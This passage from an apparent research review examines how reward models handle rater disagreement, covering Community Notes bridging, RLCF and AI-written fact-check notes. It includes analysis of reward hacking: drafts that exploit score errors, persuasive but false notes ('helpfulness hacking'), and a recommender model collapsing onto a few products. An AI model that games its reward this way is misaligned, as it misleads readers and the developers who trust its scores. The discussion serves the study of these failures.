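A simpler method changes only the training objective. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate how contested a pair is from $n$ votes and turn the result into a margin:

$$m = \frac{|\,n_A - n/2\,|}{n/2},$$

where $n_A$ is the number of votes for response A. Ten votes that split 10–0 give a margin of 1, a 6–4 split gives 0.2 and a 5–5 split gives 0. Training then minimises

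$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

A larger margin makes the reward model separate the two scores further. When the scores are initially equal, a unanimous pair pushes them apart about 46% harder than an evenly split pair. The evenly split pair still trains the model to score the original rater's choice higher.

Most datasets don't have ten votes per pair, so the researchers asked Llama-3 70B for ten answers instead. The variation in one language model's answers may be only weakly related to how much people disagree. To test the method, the researchers had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On 100 pairs from the datasets used in training, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.73 to 0.75. On 50 pairs from other datasets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but with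 so few pairs the gain could well be due to chance.

### A mean and a spread for each response

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response two numbers, a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$. They treat the response's value in any one judgment as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The chance of preferring A is then

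$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped normal curve. A response that some people love and others hate should have a large spread.

Comparisons alone can't determine both the gap between the means and the combined spread. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fraction inside the brackets must be about 0.25, which fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 or a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing. Comparing each response with many others could in principle recover the relative spreads, but preference data are usually too sparse for that.

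Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. Suppose the anchors are at −1 and +1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the upper one. Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, so the mean is 1. 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.

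In practice, the anchor labels come from AI. Either Skywork, a published reward model, or a DeepSeek language model scores every response, and the thresholds separate the bottom and top quarters from the rest. The learned spread therefore reflects both how much raters disagree and how hard the AI's score is to predict.

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets with several judgments per pair, including PersonalLLM, whose judges are ten reward models. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, with Llama-3.2-1B as the underlying model.

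| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority vote | Mean and spread, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

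With this small model, adding a spread without anchors lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, compared with a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Skywork anchors gave the best or joint-best result on every dataset. With an 8B model trained on MultiPref, accuracy rose from 72.6% for Bradley-Terry to 78.3% with a spread and 82.9% with both a spread and Skywork anchors. On HelpSteer2, all the 8B models scored between 85% and 89%.

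It is hard to tell how much of this comes from modelling disagreement. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its anchor labels pass on information from a much better reward model. To isolate the benefit of the spread, we'd need to compare the method with a Bradley-Terry model that also learns from the anchor labels, but Fang and colleagues don't include that baseline. They also discard every pair with an exact 50/50 split, although those are the most contested pairs in the data.

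The spread may still be useful when choosing between responses. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The first has the higher mean, but the second has the higher 25th percentile (0.16 versus −0.35). Fang and colleagues found that picking responses by a low percentile led to higher scores from a separate reward model. Like bridging, this method avoids responses that some people strongly dislike. However, it penalizes a response equally whether the low ratings come from a consistent minority or from careless raters.

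### Three populations behind a 60/40 split

A pooled model gives a 60/40 split the same score gap whether every rater picks response A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. The gap is also the same if 20% of raters always pick A and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random, because A then gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes.

| Population | Picks for A | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees when asked twice | Ties, if raters can choose them |
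|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Most raters have no preference | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The disagreement margin depends only on how the votes split, so it is the same for all three populations. The variance-aware model has to fit the same 60%, and anchor labels from an AI judge contain no information about which raters disagreed. A committee of reward models scores only the text, so it doesn't use the split.

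In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall lean towards one response over the other, however many people vote. Asking the same raters again reveals stable differences between them. If different raters disagree more often than a single rater does when asked twice, some of the disagreement is persistent. The gap between these two rates is 48 points with two stable camps and zero when everyone leans the same way. Offering a tie option also shows how many raters have no preference.

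Measuring this for every pair would take far too many judgments. But a developer could estimate how much of the dataset's disagreement is persistent by asking raters to judge a few hundred pairs twice and averaging the difference across those pairs. The second judgment would have to come late enough that raters don't just repeat the first from memory. If the average difference were close to zero, a viewpoint factor could explain little of the disagreement.

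| Method | Rater identities | Several raters per pair | Repeated judgments by the same rater | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee vote or HH-Clean | No | No | No | Published reward models |
| CleanRM or learned weights | No | No | No | A trusted sample |
| Disagreement margin | No | No, if a language model supplies the votes | No | A language model |
| Mean and spread with anchors | No | Yes, for vote shares | No | Coarse quality labels |
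| Repeat test | Only to match a rater's two judgments | Yes | Yes | None |
| Viewpoint factor | Yes | No, if a network reads the responses | No | Many judgments per rater |

Repeated judgments can show that the people who chose B would choose it again, but not why. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a persistent difference may come from different values or just from different readings of the instructions. Repeats of a single pair also can't show whether the same people agree with each other on other pairs. A viewpoint factor uses that information and doesn't need anyone to judge a pair twice.

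## Training a language model to maximise a shared score

Most tests of a shared score check whether it predicts people's choices. Training a language model on the score requires it to be accurate on a wider range of responses, because training searches for the responses that score highest, including kinds that no rater has judged. A score can rank ordinary responses well and still be badly wrong about those.

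### Community feedback as a reward

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a bridged score as a training signal. Three of its authors work on Community Notes at X. They want both people and language models to write notes, but only people to rate them. The ratings would then help train the models, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF).

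A reward model would first predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note. The Community Notes factorization would then remove the effects of rater leniency and viewpoint from these predicted ratings to give the draft's expected intercept. Reinforcement learning would train the language model to write drafts with higher expected intercepts.

Suppose the simulated jury has four raters with a viewpoint factor of +1 and one with a factor of −1. As in the earlier examples, zero lies halfway between the camps, and we ignore leniency and the penalties.

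| Draft | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at −1 | Average of the five | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training would push the language model towards the one-sided draft if it maximised the average rating, but towards the neutral draft if it maximised the expected intercept.

A simpler reward would be the chance that X publishes the note, but publication also depends on how many people see the post. A note needs about ten ratings to qualify, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer. A model trained to predict publication would therefore partly learn which posts are popular. A simulated jury can avoid this problem by giving every draft the same number of ratings.

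According to the newsletter Turing Post, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF in a second sense, for training on signals from the scientific community, such as citation counts and upvotes. Those signals measure total support, regardless of who gives it.

### What X has trained

X has come nearest to carrying out the proposal. Miller and colleagues describe its Community Writer, an AI system that submits notes through the same interface that outside developers use. One of the system's two writing models is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. They say this training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful", but they don't specify the reward, which could be an expected intercept or something much simpler. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a language model trained on the expected intercept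 with one trained on average ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X published, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. It is hard to know how much of this success comes from CN Grok's training, because other parts of the system raise the success rate without improving the writing. They pick posts that are likely to get a published note, reject weak drafts and delete notes whose early ratings look bad.

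On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit notes from both CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 model, if both drafts passed the filters. Comparing those pairs would be a better test of what the extra training added, although the two models also had different prompts. Miller and colleagues don't report how the notes compared.

X has also let raters' comments shape AI notes directly. In Collaborative Notes, launched in February 2026, a language model drafts a note, raters suggest changes, and the model rewrites the draft. At the launch, Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described the feature as "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). The process described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) changes the text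 of a note, which is different from training the model that wrote it.

They examined 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and found that later versions had higher intercepts than first drafts. Some of the rise may be chance, because X replaces a draft more readily when raters reject it, and a draft that did badly with a handful of raters will tend to be followed by one that does better, even if the rewriting didn't improve the note. The median collaborative note had five raters. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

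### Choosing drafts with a simulated jury

A developer can also use a reward without training the language model, by generating many drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) described such a system before the RLCF proposal appeared. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined information from notes X had not published. The system then predicted how a random sample of Community Notes raters would judge each draft.

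A neural network predicted how each rater would rate a draft, using the text of the post and the draft and the rater's leniency and viewpoint factor. The researchers trained and tested it on 2.1 million real ratings. It gave a probability for each possible rating, and the system drew a rating at random with those probabilities. If every juror has a 60% chance of calling a draft helpful, random draws keep the jury's support at about 60%, whereas always taking the most likely rating would make the jury unanimous.

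The Community Notes algorithm computed an intercept from the jury's ratings. The system also discarded drafts that were too long, contained opinions or biased language, or cited links missing from the original notes. On older posts with known ratings, the jury picked the highest-scoring note 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing.

De, Baxter and colleagues then showed recruited participants the selected drafts for 100 posts. Participants preferred the drafts to the best existing note 75.2% of the time and, in a follow-up, to a plain summary by the same language model 61.5% of the time. The follow-up is the better test of the score because an AI wrote both texts from the same notes.

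Even so, the 61.5% may be partly due to the filters for opinion and biased language, and neither comparison shows what bridging adds. To measure that, the system would have to choose from the same 100 drafts twice, once by expected intercept and once by average predicted rating. People with different viewpoints could then compare the two chosen drafts.

### AI-written notes in front of real raters

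Participants in a study may judge notes differently from people who rate them on X. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, therefore submitted AI-written notes to X and let its volunteers rate them. They used Grok-4-fast for the research, prompted GPT-5-mini to write the notes rather than training it on ratings, and screened the drafts with a small model supplied by X. The study tests whether a language model can satisfy a bridging system, which RLCF requires.

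Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and together the notes received 108,169 ratings. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

That comparison is unfair to the AI notes because the AI writer could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, so the median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22.

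The intercept penalty turns this difference in the number of ratings into a difference in score. Suppose raters like two notes equally, so that each note's ratings average 0.5 after leniency and viewpoint are subtracted. By Laprevotte's formula, the note with 51 ratings gets an intercept of 0.43 and the note with 22 gets 0.36. Only the first passes X's threshold of 0.40.

To deal with this, Li and Bakker first modelled individual ratings, which the penalty doesn't affect. The AI notes scored higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

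| Raters | Advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The paper concludes that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. Their advantage is positive in all three groups but close to zero on the right. When the model treats viewpoint as a continuous number, the advantage reaches zero at a viewpoint factor of about +0.55 and is negative beyond that. For someone who cares about bridging, this is less impressive than the overall advantage suggests.

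They also recalculated the notes' scores using only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but there was no reliable difference in how many would be published. Reading order could still matter, because someone who has learned the facts from one note may find the next one less useful. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favored the AI note and 13.2% favored the human one.

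The tags raters can attach to explain their ratings suggest where the AI notes' advantage came from. Among favorable ratings, 58.2% praised the AI notes' sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes. Among less favorable ratings, raters called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% compared with 22.3%). But they tagged both kinds as incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes). They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

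### How optimisation exploits a score

When a system picks the draft with the highest score, it tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation and are independent of quality. The top-scoring draft out of 100 will score about 3.5 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above average, compared with about 2.5 for the best draft in the set. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the quality of the chosen draft falls to 1.1 above average.

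In this example, choosing by the score still beats choosing at random. Training can do worse because it changes what the language model writes. The new drafts may differ from anything in the data used to build the score, and the score's errors on them can be much larger. If training keeps raising the score while real quality falls, the developer has over-optimised the score.

Adding simulated raters doesn't solve this, because one network predicts all their ratings. If the network overrates notes with official-looking links by 0.1 for every simulated rater, the expected intercept is also 0.1 too high, however many raters are added. The factorization can attribute an error to viewpoint only when the error differs between the camps, so bridging doesn't protect against an error that is the same for both.

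Real raters can share a mistake too. Li, De and colleagues worry about "helpfulness hacking", where notes are persuasive but inaccurate. Suppose both camps would rate an accurate note 0.75, while a polished but false note gets 0.9 from people who miss the error and 0 from people who check. The false note averages 0.81 if 10% of each camp check, which is higher than the accurate note's score, but only 0.72 if 20% check, which is lower.

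Li, De and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistance. One AI would attack the note, look for counter-evidence and check whether the sources support it, while another would defend it, and the rater would judge between them. In the example, this would work if it raised the share of raters who notice the error from 10% to 20%. They acknowledge that the assistants could be wrong in the same way as the writer. The tags in the field evaluation make their worry more plausible, since the AI notes gained on sourcing and tone but not on perceived correctness.

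They also expect training on the expected intercept alone to produce a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they propose also rewarding notes for novelty in style, framing or research. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) pursues the same combination for language models in general. The two rewards need careful balancing, because an unusual note can easily be a bad one. Rewarding novelty only in drafts that already score well would probably be safer.

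Uniformity matters more when one system writes a large share of the text, as the Community Writer now does. Indicator, an online publication, reported in May 2026 that the topics AI writers published on, and the languages they used, reflected how their operators had set them up.

The success rate can also influence which posts get notes. X lets an AI writer submit 50 notes a day if its net success rate is 10%, and 500 if it is 20%. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged ballot counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, but none of the notes submitted by people and AI writers passed the rating process. An operator who wants a larger quota does better by avoiding such posts. RLCF wouldn't create this incentive if training only compared drafts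 about the same post, but a system that also chooses its posts would face it.

Developers already have general ways to limit over-optimisation. The usual one is to train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before training, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise that distance. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead train against a substitute for expert judgment in repeated rounds, stopping each round at the point of over-optimisation. A developer using RLCF could do something similar by collecting real ratings of the newest drafts and updating the simulated jury before training further.

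### Training on a product's average score

A study in online shopping gives some direct evidence of what happens when a language model trains on the part of a score that is the same for everyone. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a customer's history and name the next product. A separate recommender model, kept fixed, scored each suggestion for that customer, and this score was the reward.

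They split the reward for customer $u$ and product $i$ into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i).$$

The mean score $m(i)$ is the product's average score over many customers' histories, which the researchers estimated from a sample of 4,000. The remainder $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is this customer's score minus that average. The researchers trained separate copies of the language model on the full reward, the mean alone and the remainder alone.

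The table shows the results for Amazon's beauty products, with 15,750 test customers and 7,819 products. In this version, the language model named each product with a "semantic identifier", a short sequence of tokens based on the product's description. The middle column is the number of products the model ranked first for at least one customer. The last column is the share of customers whose actual next product was in the model's top ten.

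| Training reward | Different first recommendations | Next product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% |
| Full reward | 837 | 8.4% |
| Product's mean score alone | 32 | 3.2% |
| Customer-specific remainder alone | 1,830 | 8.1% |

Training on random rewards left the variety of recommendations almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the drop. Training on the mean score alone reduced the first recommendations to 32 products for all 15,750 customers. We would expect this, because a reward that ignores the customer is highest when everyone gets the single product with the highest mean. The language model had not reached that point when training stopped. Doubling the weight of the mean in the full reward cut the number of products from 837 to 358.

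The drop in variety under the full reward is more surprising, because that reward does depend on the customer. When the recommender model ranked the products itself, it put 3,407 different products first. The language model trained on the same scores learned little of that variety.

One likely reason is that the mean is easier to learn. During training, the language model suggests 16 products for a customer, and the training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a product's mean reward is 0.2 higher than its rivals', and the customer-specific part is +1 for half the customers and −1 for the other half. Until the language model can tell the two halves apart, the customer-specific parts cancel out, while the extra 0.2 favours the product for every customer from the start.

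The overall accuracy figures in the table don't show some of the losses. Training on the full reward barely changed the 8.5% for beauty products. But among customers whose next product was of middling popularity, accuracy fell by between 9% and 56% in all four settings the researchers tried. These settings combined two product categories with two ways of naming products, one of which, "atomic" identifiers, gives each product its own token.

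| Setting | Starting model | Full reward | Mean alone | Remainder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, semantic identifiers | 1,317 | 837 | 32 | 1,830 |
| Beauty, atomic identifiers | 857 | 544 | 346 | 829 |
| Sports, semantic identifiers | 840 | 169 | 15 | 699 |
| Sports, atomic identifiers | 463 | 168 | 130 | 266 |

Training on the mean alone gave the least variety in every setting, though the margin differed. Removing the mean from the reward always gave more variety than the full reward did, but in three of the four settings it gave less than the starting model had. The mean is therefore one cause of the narrowing, but probably not the only one.

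Larger training steps made the narrowing worse. With atomic identifiers and the mean alone, the beauty count fell from 705 to 346 to 194 as the researchers increased the step size. Making $\beta$, the usual safeguard, ten times larger had little effect, changing the count under the full reward by no more than about 23 products in any setting.

### From products to AI responses

RLCF would keep the part of each rating that belongs to the note and discard the part that depends on the rater's viewpoint. Li, Li and colleagues get their best variety by keeping the viewpoint part and discarding the part that belongs to the product. Their experiment that ended with 32 products is the closest to RLCF.

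The resemblance has limits, because a recommender fails if it shows everyone the same 32 products, whereas Community Notes has to show every reader of a post the same note. A developer who wants a single language model for everyone may also be content to give two people the same answer to the same question.

The two rewards also differ in whether they depend on the prompt. In the shopping experiment, the prompt is the customer's history, and a product's mean score is the same whatever that history is. A note's expected intercept depends on the post. The best note about a vaccine would be useless under a post about an election, so training on the intercept can't lead the model to write the same note for every post.

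A mean score is also not a bridged score, because it gives more weight to larger groups of customers. Bridging could change which product wins, but every customer would still see the same winner.

AI responses carry the same danger when a feature raises the score whatever the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that most raters prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, and that the score would still favour lists if both groups of raters counted equally. A language model can add a list to every answer without learning which questions suit one, much as the recommender could suggest a popular product without using the customer's history. A developer could check for this before training by measuring how much of the score depends on length, layout and tone across unrelated prompts.

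The shopping experiment also suggests a milder correction than removing the shared part. Li, Li and colleagues capped the mean scores of the top 10% of products, which restored 63–77% as much variety as removing the mean entirely. A developer using RLCF could similarly stop increasing a draft's reward once its expected intercept is comfortably above the 0.40 that X requires. This would reduce the pressure to make every note as inoffensive as possible. Nobody seems to have tried this on notes, and it wouldn't address false notes that both camps like.

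## What the estimated quality score measures, and whose judgment it removes

A developer who fits a viewpoint model keeps only part of each rater's judgment. Whether this improves the training signal depends on why the developer asked people for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three things raters can do through their labels: extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over how the system behaves.

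### Three readings of a rater's label

On the extension reading, raters should answer as the designers would. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT project in this group because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A rater's own viewpoint is then an error, but removing it may not give the designers' judgment. The item intercept predicts the judgment of a rater at zero on the viewpoint axis, and the designers may be somewhere else. In the earlier case of the long answer with a small mistake, the quality term favored response B by 0.5, while raters at +1 favored response A by 0.5. Designers at +1 would want the score that favors A. They could judge some pairs, estimate their viewpoint factor from those judgments, and score responses at that value.

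Raters can also provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated medication dose is correct. Removing viewpoint corrects an error if people's viewpoints lead them to misjudge the fact, but it can also discard knowledge. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation are often the ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. Their ratings will differ consistently from other people's, and a viewpoint term picks up consistent differences whether they come from bias or knowledge.

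Sometimes the question is what a community thinks, for example whether it finds a word offensive. If 30% of people find the word offensive and 70% don't, the right answer is 30%, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentage instead of reducing it to a yes or no. If zero on the viewpoint scale were halfway between the two camps, the intercept would give 50%. Factorization could still estimate the opinions of people who never rated the word, but the developer should then add the viewpoints back and average over the population.

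On the authority reading, raters act as a "mini-legislature". Their decisions bind the developer because they are a random, representative group and the developer has agreed to defer to them. A vote can't be an error in the same sense, so removing viewpoint discards something that should count. Legislatures sometimes require broad support instead of a simple majority, and a developer could defend bridging as that kind of voting rule. The defense would have to appeal to fairness, because there is no correct answer for the rule to recover. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point but allows that a minority group may deserve extra weight. Dropping raters because they disagree with the others is much harder to defend on this reading.

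Coyne recommends different readings for different questions. The last column below applies them to viewpoint models.

| Question for raters | Recommended reading | Effect of removing viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Corrects bias, but may discard what affected people know |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's standards | Discards part of the answer |
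| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | Changes the voting rule |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | Helps only if the designers are at zero |

Coyne therefore wants developers to collect separate judgments for separate qualities. Most preference datasets record answers to one broad question. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could interpret this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If raters interpret it differently, a viewpoint axis may partly separate them by how they read the instructions.

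### Labels with no stable preference behind them

All three readings assume that the rater had a judgment to report. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some had no opinion and answered anyway. In other cases, people weigh real considerations but form the preference on the spot, so their answer depends on what they happen to notice.

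To look for this in preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw a model answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help three times, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistencies on identical text by cause and attributed 25 to a missing opinion. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the scores themselves because they assigned that cause partly based on the text's content. An unstable score for a greeting, for example, counted as a missing opinion almost by definition.

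The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

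Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels towards permissiveness. The scale might produce some of this pattern. Someone who considers nearly every prompt very harmful gives scores close to 100 and has little room to be inconsistent, while a more permissive person uses the middle of the scale, where scores can move in both directions. In that case, the filter would remove a permissive viewpoint along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

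*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use stored information about the user, tested how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Ten participants judged pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, with a margin of error of at least ten points. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

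Random picks would agree half the time, so 68% agreement is lower than it sounds. If every pair were equally unstable and nobody chose a tie, a rater would pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement would also be 68% if raters had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A model that captured every rater's tastes perfectly would predict 80% of single picks in the first case and 68% in the second. This low limit on accuracy may be one reason individual terms added nothing on Community Alignment.

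People probably judge how similar two responses are more consistently than they judge which is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored similarity on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. Repeating one of five scores is harder than choosing the same response twice. However, similarity may also be easier to judge than quality.

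### What unstable labels do to a viewpoint factor

Suppose a rater has a stable preference for the longer answer in 70% of pairs, but each pick has a 20% chance of going against the rater's preference. The rater will then pick the longer answer 62% of the time. The rater's measured lean toward longer answers shrinks from 20 points above 50% to 12, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many judgments to estimate it equally well.

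If all raters are equally inconsistent, the quality gaps and viewpoint gaps shrink together, and responses mostly keep their order. The damage is greater when some raters are more inconsistent than others. The penalties pull erratic raters, like new ones, towards zero on the viewpoint axis, and some of their taste then counts as quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better noise models could handle these failures, for example a Bradley-Terry model with a reliability number for each rater. They answer that different failures need different remedies: a developer should exclude or discount a label that reflects no opinion, but should rewrite the question if the answer depends on its wording. The objection seems right about random instability, which a reliability number can describe. Such a number works less well for errors that all lean one way, and it doesn't cover raters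 who consistently read the question in different ways. If some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, they would all pass every repeat test.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could also shift judgments. Raters who spend long periods on distressing material might come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user. This hypothesis is motivated mainly by reports about content moderators. The paper has no rater data, but it proposes an audit that could test the hypothesis.

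A larger dataset wouldn't remove the bias that strained raters introduce. If they make a share $f$ of the judgments, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting response by $\delta$, the pooled preference shifts toward that response by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many people take part.

A viewpoint factor wouldn't remove this shift either if it affected raters equally all along the viewpoint axis. The model would count the shift as quality, as it does when raters vote for the outcome they expect. If only one vendor's staff are strained, the model might find an axis that separates vendors. But each rater has a single fixed factor, so the model can't capture how a rater's judgment changes late in a session. A developer with timestamps and rater identities could check for this drift by comparing early and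 late judgments from the same session.

### A harm that only a small group notices

Stable, honest judgments can lose their influence when few people share them. Suppose a chatbot recommends a three-day fast to someone who wants to lose weight, and doesn't warn that fasting can be dangerous for people who take insulin. Among 100 raters, four take insulin and rate the response 0.1. The other 96 don't notice the problem and rate it 0.9. A second response includes the warning, and everyone rates it 0.8 because it is a little longer.

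A viewpoint model can fit these ratings well by placing the four at one end of an axis and recording that the first response doesn't suit them. If zero on that axis is at the raters' mean, the first response's quality score is its plain average, 0.87, which is higher than the safer response's score. The minority objection to removing viewpoint is that the model would score the responses this way even if the four had objected to a danger, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes that from an objection to style.

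In defense of bridging, the score doesn't have to put zero at the mean. If zero is halfway between the four and everyone else, the two groups count equally and the first response drops to 0.50. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes an even more protective rule, max-min agreement, which ranks each item by its approval in the least supportive group, whatever that group's size. Under this rule, the first response scores 0.10.

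| How the score combines raters | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Insulin users and everyone else count equally | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Least supportive group only | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Two camps divided by taste for length count equally | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The last row shows when the reply fails. Suppose the strongest disagreement among the 100 raters is about length, with 50 raters in each camp and two insulin users in each. Both camps then give the first response an average of 0.87, so bridging between them doesn't change the result. Bridging could help Republicans in the Birdwatch survey because they made up about a fifth of it and differed from Democrats on the main axis. The four insulin users are much harder to find because there are so few of them and they agree with the other raters about most things.

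The developer could add an axis, but the usual test would probably reject it. If 2% of responses contain this kind of danger, insulin users' ratings of those responses make up 0.08% of the data. Andreou and Sirivianos measured a typical error of about 0.29 for Community Notes with two axes. In a model with that error, predicting all of those insulin users' ratings perfectly would reduce the error by about 0.3%. A third axis reduced Andreou and Sirivianos's error by a similarly small amount, and they kept two. A test based on average prediction error gives a small group little influence over which disagreements the model can represent.

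The group may also be missing from most of the data. With four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, 85% of pairs would have no insulin user among their raters. A network that takes the responses as input could learn from the remaining pairs, but only if the dangerous responses share a recognisable feature.

Community Notes has a shortage of raters in small language communities. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and that X published 7.8% of them, against 10.9% overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.7%, so most of the shortfall came from having too few raters rather than from how the algorithm treated the ratings it had. Hindi notes stayed below the overall rate even after the adjustment.

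A developer who knows which groups are at risk can recruit more of their members or count their objections separately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how demographic groups decide that something is unsafe. Most groups had rules that flagged items the majority called safe. The paper proposes adding those rules to the majority's model, so that one group's objection is enough to flag an item. This would protect the insulin users if the dataset recorded who they were. The added rules can only make the model more cautious, so each new group would increase the number of harmless responses it flags.

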